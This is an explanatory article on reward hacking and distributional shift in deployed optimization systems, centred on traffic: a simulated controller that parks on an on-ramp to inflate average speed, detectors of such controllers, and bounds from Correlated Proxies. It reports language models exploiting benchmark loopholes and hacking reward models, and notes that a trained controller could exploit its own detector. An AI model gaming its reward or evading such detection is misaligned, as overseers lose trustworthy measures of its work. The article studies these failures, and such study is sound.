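# Reward hacking and distributional shift in deployed optimization: cases from urban mobility and location services

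## Reward hacking, distributional shift and who bears the errors

An optimization system is a deployed computer system that senses its surroundings and continually adjusts its actions to increase a numerical objective. Examples include navigation apps, ride-hailing platforms, food-delivery dispatchers and driverless taxis, with objectives such as minutes saved or meals delivered on time. In *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*, Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018) distinguish these systems from older information systems, which store and pass on knowledge of a world they treat as fixed. An optimization system changes the world as it operates, and those changes appear in the data it later collects.

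Two failures recur in deployed optimization systems. In reward hacking, the system improves its metric in a way that defeats the metric's purpose. In distributional shift, it encounters conditions unlike those its builders prepared it for. The resulting errors often affect some users more than others, and sometimes affect people who never used the app.

### Proxies and how they fail

People want a transport system to, for example, get them to their destination on time without endangering them or those who live along the road. This outcome is the true objective, and usually nobody measures it directly. A computer cannot optimize a quantity it has no measurement of, so engineers choose a measurable substitute, the proxy objective, and build the system to raise or lower that instead. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called the reward.

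A proxy is normally a sensible choice. While people drive as they usually do, a higher average speed means less time lost in traffic. The base policy is the ordinary behaviour under which somebody judged the proxy to be good, and that judgement may hold only under that behaviour. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy in a way that fails the true objective. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and can earn that reward by pushing things under the table.

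*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists six causes of reward hacking, three of which matter most for transport.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists partly observed goals first among the sources of reward hacking. An office-cleaning robot can check whether the office is clean only through its cameras, so if its reward depends on how few messes it sees, it can earn as much by shutting them off as by cleaning. A delivery platform that records only arrival times has a similar problem because it has no data on how the rider got there.

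Goodhart's law, a principle from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Amodei and colleagues imagine a designer who notices that, under ordinary conditions, a cleaning robot's success rises with the amount of bleach it uses. If the designer then rewards the robot for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain.

A feedback loop occurs when a system's outputs change the data it next learns from. The standard example is an advertising program that shows popular advertisements in larger type. Larger type brings more clicks, which count as popularity, so an advertisement that briefly does well by chance can stay on top permanently. Amodei and colleagues treat this as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the measure stops reflecting its purpose because it amplifies itself.

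They list three remaining causes. Large systems are complex, which leaves more places for a loophole. Abstract rewards are measured by a learned model, which has faults of its own. Finally, the reward is physically held in a sensor or circuit that the system could tamper with.

No choice of measure removes the problem entirely. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true objective. They prove that, over all possible behaviours, a proxy is unhackable only if it is equivalent to the true objective or if one of the two is constant. That standard is very demanding. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical one, under which reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves people worse off than the base policy did.

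It is harder to say how common reward hacking is. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 first-hand accounts of surprising machine behaviour from the work of over 100 researchers, and argue that reward hacking persists in large modern models. Such accounts show that it happens, but not how often. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, warns against pooling cases into a single rate because the term covers several distinct mechanisms. In one comparison it cites, DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases on a benchmark of tool use, while R1-Zero, a sibling model with additional reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The difference is consistent with harder optimization finding more loopholes, but it comes from a single model family tested under a single protocol.

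### Side effects and the width of the objective

Amodei and colleagues distinguish reward hacking from negative side effects. In their example of a side effect, a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, so it knocks over a vase of water in its path. The robot delivers the box but damages something the objective left out. In reward hacking, the task itself fails, as when the office stays dirty while the score goes up. It is therefore useful to ask in each case whether people got what the system was supposed to deliver.

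Whether a harm counts as reward hacking or a side effect can depend on how broadly the true objective is defined. Suppose an app sends a driver down a residential street and saves her four minutes. If the true objective is that this driver arrives sooner, the app has achieved it, and the noise and danger on the street are side effects. But suppose the true objective is that people in the city lose less time to traffic, and her detour delays other drivers by a total of six minutes. Then the app has scored well on its proxy but failed at the true objective, which is reward hacking. A more exact name for this fault is scope misspecification, meaning that the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area, time or population. Several cases in urban mobility could be classified either way, and for these it is more informative to ask whose time, safety or income the proxy left out than to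 insist on one label.

In economics, an externality is a harm to people outside the exchange between a service and its users. Amodei and colleagues connect side effects to externalities, remarking that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, put the idea into symbols. Let θ stand for the settings of a system, let B(θ) be the real benefit of those settings to everyone they affect, and let B̂(θ) be the provider's own model of that benefit. Assume, generously, that the provider wants to do good as well as make money. It will choose the settings θ* that look best according to B̂, whereas with full knowledge of B it would have chosen θ°. The externality is the difference:

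ΔB = B(θ*) − B(θ°)

It is negative when the provider's ignorance does harm. If B̂ adds up only users' benefits, it leaves out the residents of a street, and even a scrupulous provider can harm them without seeing it in its own figures. For one well-behaved class of benefit functions, Kulynych and colleagues show that the loss grows roughly with the square of the error in B̂ when the error is small. Doubling a small mistake about people's needs then roughly quadruples the loss.

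### Three forms of distributional shift

A system with a faultless objective can still fail when the conditions it meets in use differ from those it learned from. This difference is called distributional shift. Developers often assume that the data for training, testing and actual use all come from the same distribution, which Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) describe as the closed-world assumption in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. A road network is an open world, meaning that nobody listed or sampled all its possible conditions before deployment.

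Distributional shift takes three basic forms. For a travel-time model, x is the information available before a trip (the hour, the weather, the number of vehicles on the road) and y is the outcome the model predicts.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while p(y|x), the probability of each outcome given the inputs, stays the same. For example, a model trained on mostly dry weekdays might be used in a wet November. Rain slows a given road as much as it always did, but the model's estimates for rainy trips are poor because the training data included few of them. More data from rainy days would help.

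Label shift is a change in the mix of outcomes, p(y), while the distribution of inputs for each outcome, p(x|y), stays the same. Suppose a model flags trips likely to run late, and a slow patch on the motorway precedes 80% of late trips and 10% of punctual ones. If 5% of all trips run late, a slow patch means a 30% chance of delay. If that share rises to 20% in a busier season, the chance is 67%. A model built on the old share will still output 30%.

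In concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcomes, p(y|x), changes even where the distribution of inputs, p(x), does not. For example, after a city removes a lane from a bridge, a trip that used to take twelve minutes might take twenty at the same hour, in the same weather and with the same number of cars. Collecting more data from before the change would not help. Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues (2025), in *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI*, describe the same problem at traffic lights, where identical queues can precede different traffic over the following minutes. They tested MetaLight, a method for adapting signal controllers to new traffic from a small number of examples. It did reasonably well under some conditions but showed errors of up to 22% under others, so even a method designed for shift may not handle every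 case.

Real events tend to combine different forms of distributional shift. A concert, for example, changes both the number of cars on the road and how traffic over the next half hour depends on that number.

Distributional shift is dangerous in practice because the system may give no sign of it. Amodei and colleagues report from their own experience that speech recognizers trained on clean recordings do badly on noisy ones, yet often still assign high confidence to their output. A travel app can likewise display a wrong arrival time exactly as it displays a correct one. Statistical corrections for covariate shift, such as giving more weight to training examples that resemble the new conditions, assume that only the inputs have changed. Amodei and colleagues point out that this assumption is untestable because the outcomes under the new conditions are still unknown.

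### Shift that the system causes

Weather, roadworks and concerts can cause a shift from outside, but a system can also cause one by acting. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gave this phenomenon its present mathematical form and includes the example of traffic forecasts influencing traffic. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a crowd leaving a large event when the main road is partly blocked. An app predicts that a small country road will be fastest, which is correct until many drivers take that road and clog it.

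*PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) models this as a concept shift with two parameters. The first, a, is the factor by which a forecast of heavy traffic reduces the chance of heavy traffic, since drivers stay away. The second, b, measures how strongly drivers are drawn to a road that the app marks as clear. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.3, the forecast lowers an 80% chance of heavy traffic on one street to 40% and raises a 20% chance on another to 44%, which reverses the order that the app had correctly forecast.

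Kehrenberg and colleagues object to calling this an example of Goodhart's law, because the law concerns measures that people manipulate, and these drivers are not manipulating anything when they try to get home.

Outside and self-caused shift usually arrive together. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the data that a system meets at time t as a blend:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) D(θ) + αₜ Pₜ

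D(θ) is the world's response to the deployed model θ, Pₜ represents outside conditions at time t, and αₜ, between 0 and 1, sets the proportions of the two. The usual remedy for shift is to retrain on recent data. Lee and Zrnic prove that retraining keeps up if the world's response to the model is mild enough and outside conditions drift slowly. It can fall far behind when outside conditions change abruptly. Even when it keeps up, retraining aims for a model that fits the conditions it has created, which, as Kehrenberg and colleagues stress, need not be the best conditions available. An app could settle into accurate forecasts of a congestion pattern that it helped to produce.

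Self-caused shift also helps explain why reward hacking is hard to foresee. Engineers check a proxy under the base policy. A strong optimizer then moves the system into situations that the base policy seldom produced, where nobody has checked whether the proxy still tracks the intended goal.

### What an average conceals

Most systems learn by minimizing an average error over everyone in the data. Suppose a service has 1,000 users, of whom 900 get wrong results 2% of the time and 100 get them 20% of the time. The average error is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%, which looks respectable. If each user makes one request, that is 38 errors, and the group of 100 gets 20 of them.

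Suppose an engineer then proposes a new model with error rates of 1% for the larger group and 25% for the smaller one. Its average error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 25% = 3.4%. Any procedure that minimizes the average will select this model, even though it makes service worse for the people who already had the worst service. They experience 25 of every 34 remaining errors.

Distributional shift can then undo even the improvement in average error. If the two groups become equal in size, perhaps because the service expands into new districts, the unchanged original model's average error rises from 3.8% to 11%, though no individual's risk has changed. The new model's average would be 13%. The new model has the lower average error only while the badly served group makes up less than a sixth of all users, and the headline figure does not show this condition.

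Worst-group error, the error rate of the group for which a system performs worst, ranks the two models in the opposite order because it rises from 20% to 25%. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) proposes training systems to minimize this rate. This differs from requiring equal error rates, which a provider can achieve by giving every group a 20% error rate.

Errors may also change the sizes of the groups. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, simulated a service that began with two equally large groups and similar accuracy for both. Users left in proportion to the errors they experienced, and the model retrained on those who stayed. Chance fluctuations were enough to upset this balance, and after 500 rounds the data held almost nobody from one of the groups, whose error rate was by then high. This feedback loop depends on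 people being able to leave. A pedestrian in front of a driverless car, or a family on a street full of diverted traffic, is not a user who can leave, and was never counted in the average error.

Such differences appear in real location data. In *Mind the Gaps*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) audited a model that predicts where phone users will go next, using records of about 4.9 million users in Texas from early 2021. The model names twenty places, and a prediction counts as correct if the person visits any of them within a week. The estimated accuracy was 39.0% for White users, 35.5% for Hispanic users, 34.6% for Asian users and 33.5% for Black users. The records do not include race, so Kumar and colleagues inferred these figures from the census composition of each user's home area, assuming that accuracy within an area is the same for everyone. The audit can therefore detect differences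 between neighbourhoods but not within them. The gap between White and Black users narrows from 5.5 to 3.2 percentage points when the analysis uses counties instead of smaller postal areas. The cause of the gaps is also unclear. Groups may differ in how regularly they travel, or the data may systematically under-record some people or places, a problem called coverage bias. Such gaps may also change over time. *FairTP* (2024), on traffic prediction, argues that a model that serves a city's regions evenly at one moment may stop doing so as traffic changes.

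### Seven harms in location services

In 2018 Gürses, Overdorf and Balsa, in *POTs*, brought these ideas together for location-based services, as grounds for tools that would let affected people push back. They attribute the harms of optimization to badly chosen objectives, and name seven ways in which an objective can be inadequate:

1. It aims at an antisocial or environmentally damaging result in the first place.
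2. It has adverse side effects.
3. It benefits only some of the users.
4. It passes the risks of experiments and of unknown conditions on to users and their surroundings.
5. It is sensitive to distributional shift.
6. It rewards states that satisfy the objective without the intended effect, which is reward hacking.
7. It loads all of the errors onto a particular group of users.

One of their examples is Pokémon Go, which people play by walking around with a phone. Players in cities find more creatures and more places to collect supplies than players in the countryside, so the game is worth less to rural players.

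The paper is short, and most of the support it cites for the seven items comes from press articles, so the list is better read as things to look for than as a finding about how often each occurs. Some of the wording is also stronger than it needs to be. In the Texas audit, for example, every group gets errors, though some get more. Later the same year, Overdorf and colleagues revised the list. They replaced the item on antisocial aims with one on mass data collection, and recast side effects as disregard for non-users and their environments. They also disputed that such harms are always accidents of design.

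Reward hacking, distributional shift and the uneven spread of errors recur in the cases that follow. Side effects occur wherever the proxy leaves out people who are not users. This happens even in the simplest case, a simulated motorway where vehicles waiting to join do not count towards the average speed.

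## A simulated traffic controller that blocks the on-ramp

Reward hacking is easiest to study in a simulator, because researchers can measure both the true objective and the proxy, and can repeat runs freely. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained a simulated automated car to join a busy motorway from an on-ramp, rewarding it for raising the average speed of all the traffic. Small neural networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop on the ramp and stay there, which raised the average speed but left the car's passengers stuck.

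### The merging experiment

Researchers use the simulator, Flow, which extends the popular traffic simulator SUMO, to study roads that human drivers share with automated cars. Most of the simulated cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard approximation of human driving in which each driver goes as fast as possible but slows down when the car in front is too close. A neural network that Pan and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning drives the rest.

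For each car it controls, the network receives the position and speed of that car and the cars immediately ahead and behind, then outputs an acceleration. None of its inputs records how long anyone has been travelling.

The true objective is a short average commute with little acceleration. The proxy replaces commute time with average speed. Faster traffic usually means shorter trips, so the substitution seems harmless. A small network earns a reasonable score by merging into the traffic, which slows the other cars slightly. A larger network scores better by never merging, because the many cars already on the motorway then don't have to brake.

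Suppose there are 20 cars on the motorway and one on the ramp, all travelling at 20 metres per second. The average speed is 20. If the ramp car stops and the others speed up to 25, the average rises to (20 × 25 + 0) / 21 = 23.8, even though the stopped car is counted as zero. The others need only exceed 21 metres per second for the average to rise. With two cars on the motorway instead of 20, they would have to exceed 30. Stopping ramp cars therefore raises the average most easily when there are few of them relative to the cars on the motorway.

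Blocking the ramp raises the average speed but can also lengthen the average trip. Over one kilometre, each of the 21 cars originally takes 50 seconds, or 1,050 seconds in total. With the ramp blocked, the 20 motorway cars take 40 seconds each, or 800 in total, so the average trip gets longer once the ramp car has taken more than 250 seconds. A car that stays on the ramp soon exceeds that, and its travel time keeps growing while it waits. Its effect on the average speed is limited because its speed cannot fall below zero.

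Average commute time can also improve while one driver becomes much worse off. If the ramp car got through in 200 seconds, the average trip would fall from 50 seconds to 47.6, although that car's driver would take four times as long as before. Pan and colleagues treat the average commute as part of the true objective, so the delay would be an improvement by their measure, but it would be a loss if judged by the worst-off driver's commute.

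### Weight, concept and scope

Pan and colleagues sort faulty proxies into three kinds, and their traffic experiments include all of them.

A misweighted proxy includes the right considerations but weights them incorrectly. If people care about both commute time and acceleration, which burns fuel, a proxy that penalizes acceleration too little leads to more emissions than they would accept. Pan and colleagues tested this proxy and another that penalizes lane changes too little.

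An ontological misspecification occurs when the proxy uses a different quantity to express the same idea. Congestion, for example, can mean long trips or low speeds, and a designer has to pick one. The controller blocks the ramp because of this kind of misspecification.

Pan and colleagues produced scope misspecification by measuring speed only near the merge, so cars outside that stretch did not count. They give the example of a city that monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. Something similar has happened with real navigation apps.

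Each fault needs a different repair. More sensors would help if the proxy covered too little road, but they would not fix the blocked ramp, where the average already includes the stopped car's speed and the problem is that speed is the wrong quantity.

### Larger networks, lower true reward

Pan and colleagues tested nine proxies, four of them for traffic. The others came from a simulator of COVID-19 restrictions, the Atari game Riverraid and a simulator of insulin treatment for diabetes. For each proxy, they trained networks whose parameter counts varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, then scored them on the true reward. Five of the nine proxies lowered the true reward, and four of those did so abruptly as the networks grew.

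| Simulator | Fault | Proxy | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Weight | Small penalty for acceleration | No fall |
| Traffic | Weight | Small penalty for lane changes | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Concept | Speed replaces commute time | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Scope | Speed measured only near the merge | Abrupt fall |
| COVID-19 | Weight | Small penalty for harm to health | No fall |
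| COVID-19 | Concept | Political cost left out | Abrupt fall |
| Riverraid | Weight | Little weight on smooth movement | No fall |
| Riverraid | Concept | Penalty for shooting | No fall |
| Insulin | Concept | Health risk replaces cost | Fall, but not abrupt |

Pan and colleagues call the abrupt changes phase transitions. On the ramp, the score changes along with the behaviour, which shifts from merging to stopping. Testing a small controller before deploying a larger one may therefore reveal nothing about what the larger one will do. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from visible trends cannot catch every case.

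Because a larger network is not always more capable, they also tested other forms of capability. In the traffic simulator, letting the controller set its acceleration more finely lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed roughly constant. In Riverraid, longer training with too little weight on smooth movement helped at first and later did harm, although network size had no such effect. In the COVID-19 simulator, better information about infections tended to lower the true reward slightly.

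Greater capability does not always lower the true reward. When Pan and colleagues rewarded the Riverraid player for surviving without shooting, larger networks flew more skilfully, passed more checkpoints and so earned more points, the true reward. The count of five in nine does not estimate how often real proxies fail, because Pan and colleagues built all nine to be faulty.

In the insulin case, the same controller could count as a success or as reward hacking, depending on which objective is treated as the true one. Pan and colleagues take the view of a patient who has to watch the cost of treatment, so cost is the true objective and health risk the proxy. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive. *Correlated Proxies* uses the same simulator but makes health the true objective and the cost of insulin the faulty proxy.

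### Detecting a controller that has gone wrong

In a real city nobody may be measuring the true objective, so Pan and colleagues asked whether a detector could find the bad controllers without that measurement. They gave each detector a trusted network, a small or medium-sized one whose behaviour people had already judged acceptable. The detector measures how much an unknown network's actions differ from the trusted network's in the same situations, and treats a large difference as grounds for suspicion.

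The researchers scored the detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad network a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect detector gets 100% and random guessing gets 50%. Across three detectors and five tasks, the results ranged from 45% to 89%.

The blocked ramp was among the harder tasks for the detectors. The test set held 7 bad networks and 16 acceptable ones, which makes 112 pairs of one bad and one acceptable network. The weakest of the three detectors had an AUROC of 52.7%, meaning that it ranked 59 of those pairs correctly. The best, which uses the range of the distances over a run instead of their mean, reached 71.4%. The samples are small, and only one researcher labelled the networks. Still, every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, so an engineer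 could not rely on any one of them for every task.

Another difficulty is that a detector that measures distance from a trusted network will flag anything unusual, including a controller that drives better. If engineers then train a controller to avoid the detector's alarm, the alarm becomes another proxy it can exploit. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this and say such detectors would have to withstand deliberate attack.

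### A definition based on ordinary driving

It is not obvious which bad outcomes count as reward hacking. If a designer rewarded cars for lengthening commutes, the result would be terrible, but the cars would not have exploited a good measure. A controller that falls slightly short of the best possible result has not necessarily exploited anything either. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan address both problems by defining reward hacking relative to the base policy.

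Under their definition, a proxy is r-correlated if it has a correlation r greater than zero with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Such a proxy is hackable if a controller that is optimal for it achieves a lower true reward than the base policy, the threshold for reward hacking given earlier.

For the merging road, the base policy is a network trained to imitate human driving, using data generated by the Intelligent Driver Model. Under this policy, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes, so speed seems a reasonable proxy. It is still hackable, because training on speed alone again produces a car that blocks the ramp, and the true reward falls far below the base policy's.

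This appears to contradict Pan and colleagues, who found a negative correlation between speed and the true reward on the same road, the only negative correlation among the environments they checked. Neither paper explains the difference, but it probably arose because they sampled different driving. Pan and colleagues took 30 runs from each of two versions of their trained controller, one from the first 1% of training and one from when it earned the most proxy reward. The later version may already have learned to block the ramp, and the early one had barely learned to drive. Laidlaw and colleagues sampled imitated human driving, in which a car almost never sits on a ramp indefinitely. They also compared individual moments, while Pan and colleagues compared whole runs, which may account for part of the difference.

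If this explanation is right, both findings can be true. A proxy's correlation with the true objective depends on how the cars are driven, so an engineer who measures it under one way of driving cannot assume it will hold under another.

### How much a correlation guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how well a new controller does by the true objective. Write π for the new controller and π₀ for the base policy. Let T be the average true reward that each achieves and P the average proxy reward, with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones. Then:

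(T(π) − T(π₀)) / σ_T ≥ (1/r) × [ (P(π) − P(π₀)) / σ_P − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

The left-hand side is the improvement in the true reward, expressed in standard deviations of the true reward under the base policy (σ_T). This is the number people care about, but they usually can't measure it.

The first term in the square brackets, which engineers can measure, is the proxy's improvement in units of its standard deviation σ_P.

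The deduction under the root has two factors. The first, 1 − r², is the share of the variation in one reward that a straight-line relation to the other leaves unexplained. It is zero for a perfectly correlated proxy. The second, χ² (chi-squared), measures how far the new controller's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. For each combination of situation and action, the square of its share of the new controller's time is divided by its share under the base policy. χ² is the sum of these ratios minus 1.

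Because of the squaring, χ² grows fast when something rare becomes common. Suppose standing still on the ramp makes up 1% of driving under the base policy. If a new controller raises the share to 10% and otherwise drives as before, χ² is 0.10²/0.01 + 0.90²/0.99 − 1 = 0.82. If it raises the share to 50%, χ² is 24.3.

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and a controller raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the deduction is √(0.36 × 1) = 0.6, so the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the deduction is 1.2 and the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have risen, but it may also have fallen by up to a quarter of a standard deviation. The bound stops guaranteeing an improvement when χ² reaches about 2.8. When χ² is 24.3, the proxy would have to rise by almost three standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement.

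Laidlaw and colleagues show that a worse proxy does not give a better guarantee, despite the factor 1/r at the front, because a weak correlation limits how large the whole right-hand side can be. At a χ² of 1, the guaranteed gain cannot exceed 0.5 if r is 0.8, or about 0.15 if r is 0.3.

### Optimization as a cause of shift

Under the bound, reward hacking is a form of distributional shift. The correlation r describes driving under the base policy, in which cars hardly ever stop permanently on an on-ramp, whereas the optimized controller operates in that situation.

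In the terms of the previous section, this is covariate shift. A stopped car still has the same speed and causes the same delay, but stopped cars have become common. To an engineer who sees only the average speed, it looks more like concept shift, because a reading of 23.8 metres per second used to go with short trips and now goes with one that never ends. Training causes this shift, and further optimization tends to make it larger.

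Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train the controller to maximize the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ², which measures how far the controller departs from the base policy. Nobody can calculate χ² exactly on a realistic road, so they train a second network to distinguish the new controller's driving from the base policy's. Its output estimates how much more often the new controller gets into each situation than the base policy does. They then update the controller, retrain the second network, and repeat.

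The true reward in the traffic simulator, given here in thousands, is negative, so scores closer to zero are better. The base policy scored −2.28. A controller trained on average speed with no penalty scored −57.38, about 25 times as bad. Adding the best penalty brought the score to −1.15. Training directly on the true reward, which is impossible when nobody can measure it, gave −0.93. The penalized controller therefore achieved about 84% of that improvement over the base policy, even though it was trained on a hackable proxy.

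Part of that success depends on tuning. When Laidlaw and colleagues made the penalty a quarter as strong as the best one, the score dropped to −54.35, nearly as bad as with no penalty at all. Making it five times as strong lowered the score much less, to −1.85, which still beat the base policy. An engineer who is unsure is therefore better off with a penalty that is too strong than one that is too weak. The reported score of −1.15 is also somewhat optimistic, because it comes from choosing the penalty strength that did best on the true reward, which nobody could do outside a simulator.

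The usual penalty in language-model training compares the actions that two models would choose in a given situation. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often situations occur under each model. This made little difference on the merging road, where the usual penalty reached −1.33, but it mattered much more for insulin. Slightly smaller doses, each close to what the base policy would have given, can lead to dangerous glucose levels over a day. The usual penalty did not improve on the base policy's score of −72.6, while the best version of their penalty reached −47.6. They also prove that a penalty on actions alone cannot in general guarantee an improvement.

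### Where the guarantee stops

The bound applies only if the new controller never does anything that the base policy never does. Otherwise, χ² is infinite because calculating it involves dividing by zero, and the data contain no evidence about whether the proxy is reliable for those actions. If the only better way to merge is a manoeuvre that human drivers do not perform, the guarantee cannot cover it. Using the bound also requires a reasonable base policy and a value for r, and estimating r requires some measurements of the true objective.

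Even where these conditions hold, the bound can be too cautious to be useful. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every r between 0 and 1 there is a problem in which some controller beats the base policy on both the proxy and the true reward while staying within the base policy's range of behaviour, yet the bound is zero or less for every controller. They also construct problems in which maximizing the bound leads to the best possible controller. An engineer has to test to find out which kind of problem a real road resembles. The guarantee also covers only the chosen true objective, so if that is the average commute, drivers on the ramp can end up worse off while the guarantee holds.

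Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take up the problem that many different true objectives can have the same correlation with a given proxy. Their method, Max-Min, trains the controller to do as well as possible against the worst of them. It yields a new lower bound. With g for the proxy gain in standard deviations, the gain in the true reward is at least:

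r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

In the example above, with r at 0.8 and g at 1, the new bound guarantees a gain of 0.8 when χ² is 1, compared with 0.5 before. When χ² is 4, it gives −0.24 instead of −0.25. Some algebra shows that the new bound is never weaker than the old one, and that both are positive exactly when g exceeds √((1 − r²) × χ²). The new bound therefore guarantees larger improvements, but only for controllers that the old bound already guaranteed would improve.

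Their traffic results are mixed. The base policy scored −1,004 in their version of the simulator and −2,280 in *Correlated Proxies*, so figures from the two papers are not comparable. Assuming a correlation of 0.3, Max-Min scored −750 on the true reward, worse than the older method's −689. On the worst-case objective, where the base policy scores zero, Max-Min scored −268 and the older method about −51,000. Max-Min greatly reduces the risk, but its worst case is still much worse than leaving the base policy in place.

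Max-Min is also sensitive to the assumed correlation, r. Liu and colleagues trained it with nine values of r from 0.1 to 0.9, and the controller did worse than the base policy on the true reward at seven of them, compared with two for the older method. They choose r sensibly, by taking the value with the best worst-case score, which doesn't require knowing the true reward. This selected 0.3, one of the two values at which Max-Min beat the base policy. But they say that neither method has a principled way to set r when it is unknown, and suggest measuring the true objective in a sample of situations. A road authority could do this by recording door-to-door times for some cars.

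### Capability and reward hacking in current systems

The networks in the 2022 experiments are tiny by today's standards, but reward hacking has not disappeared as systems have grown. In the DeepSeek comparison described earlier, additional reinforcement learning was associated with far more exploited loopholes on tool-use tasks for language models. *Correlated Proxies* reports a similar effect from training a language model against a flawed reward. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters to score well on a small reward model, and its score from a much larger one, which stood in for the true objective, fell from 16.37 to 9.16. With enough training, the larger reward model proved hackable too. These comparisons support the claim that stronger optimization of a flawed reward still produces reward hacking in 2025 and 2026, including in language-model agents. However,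 they vary how a model is trained, and none isolates the effect of general capability. They therefore do not establish that each more capable generation hacks rewards more often, and Pan and colleagues' own results, which showed no fall for four of nine proxies, give reason to doubt that assumption.

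## Navigation apps and traffic on residential streets

A navigation app such as Waze or Google Maps estimates the fastest route to its user's destination. When a motorway is congested, that route may run through a nearby town, on streets designed for local traffic. The driver saves some time, but residents are exposed to noise, danger and road wear. In the years before the COVID-19 pandemic, residents of Los Angeles, of Leonia in New Jersey and of several French towns complained about this traffic, and local governments tried to stop it. In most simulations, drivers save time by following an app, but the results differ on whether apps move traffic onto small streets or off them.

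### How an app chooses a route

An app stores the road network as junctions joined by road segments and gives each segment a travel time. If cars are crossing a 500-metre segment at 30 km/h, its time is one minute. Waze gets much of its traffic information from its users' phones, according to a 2021 report by Johnson, Lieberman and colleagues for the Safe Routes Partnership, a US walking and cycling organization. A search algorithm adds up the times along possible paths and returns the path with the smallest total. The companies keep the details secret, but a volunteer who has edited Waze's map since 2010 identifies the algorithm as A*, a standard method that finds the best path without checking every one, in AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns' streets* (2023).

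Suppose a 6-kilometre stretch of motorway runs past a town, and the 5-kilometre route through the town takes 10 minutes at 30 km/h. At 100 km/h the motorway takes 3.6 minutes, so drivers stay on it. Once motorway traffic slows below 36 km/h, the town route is faster. At 35 km/h the detour saves about 17 seconds, and an app that compares only travel times will recommend it. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) notes that such savings are sometimes negligible. It also lists problems the detours cause for other people, including traffic jams, noise, pollution and extra road repairs.

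None of these harms is included in the sum of travel times. Phone data include speed, so travel time is easy to measure, but they don't show children crossing the road or the town's resurfacing bill. Waze sorts roads into five classes, from freeway to street. Camille Combe, co-author of a French report on congestion, told AlgorithmWatch that this system does not distinguish a street leading to a school or hospital from any other urban street. Providers also compete for drivers, so they have little commercial reason to count harms to residents who don't use the app.

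*Who Breathes the Detour?* (Zeiter, Riehl and Kouvelas, 2026) distinguishes between vehicle emissions and exposure, which is the pollution people breathe. Pollution from a road typically falls to background levels within a few hundred metres. Rerouting a car from a motorway in open country to a village high street can therefore increase people's exposure even if the car emits no more than before.

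### Pigou's two roads

A two-road example that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou shows how much time drivers can lose when each picks the fastest route. Everyone is driving from the same suburb to the same city. The highway always takes 1 hour, however many cars use it. The shortcut takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers on it, so it takes 0.1 hours if a tenth of the drivers use it and 1 hour if they all do.

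The shortcut is never slower than the highway, so everyone takes it, x reaches 1 and the average trip takes 1. Economists and computer scientists call this selfish routing, meaning that each driver minimizes her own time and ignores the delay she causes to others. For any split, the average time is:

x × x + (1 − x) × 1 = 1 − x + x²

The average travel time is lowest when x is ½. Half the drivers then take half an hour and the other half take an hour, for an average of 0.75 hours. The price of anarchy is the ratio of the average when drivers choose selfishly to the lowest possible average, which here is 1/0.75, or 4/3. The better split will not last if drivers choose freely, because anyone on the highway could halve their trip by switching.

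An app changes how many drivers know about the shortcut. If only app users know about it, and they are a fraction p of all drivers, the average trip takes 1 − p + p². This average falls from 1 to 0.75 as adoption rises to half of all drivers, then returns to 1 as the rest install the app. Researchers have applied the same idea to more realistic networks. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) cites several studies that use the price of anarchy to link widespread app use with less efficient traffic.

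So far the example includes only drivers' travel time. If each car on the shortcut also harms the people who live beside it by an amount c, measured in the same units as travel time, the total travel time plus harm per driver becomes 1 − x + x² + cx, which is lowest when x is (1 − c)/2. When c is 0.2, the best share of drivers on the shortcut drops from 50% to 40%.

| Share on the shortcut | Average driving time | Cost to residents | Total |
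|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
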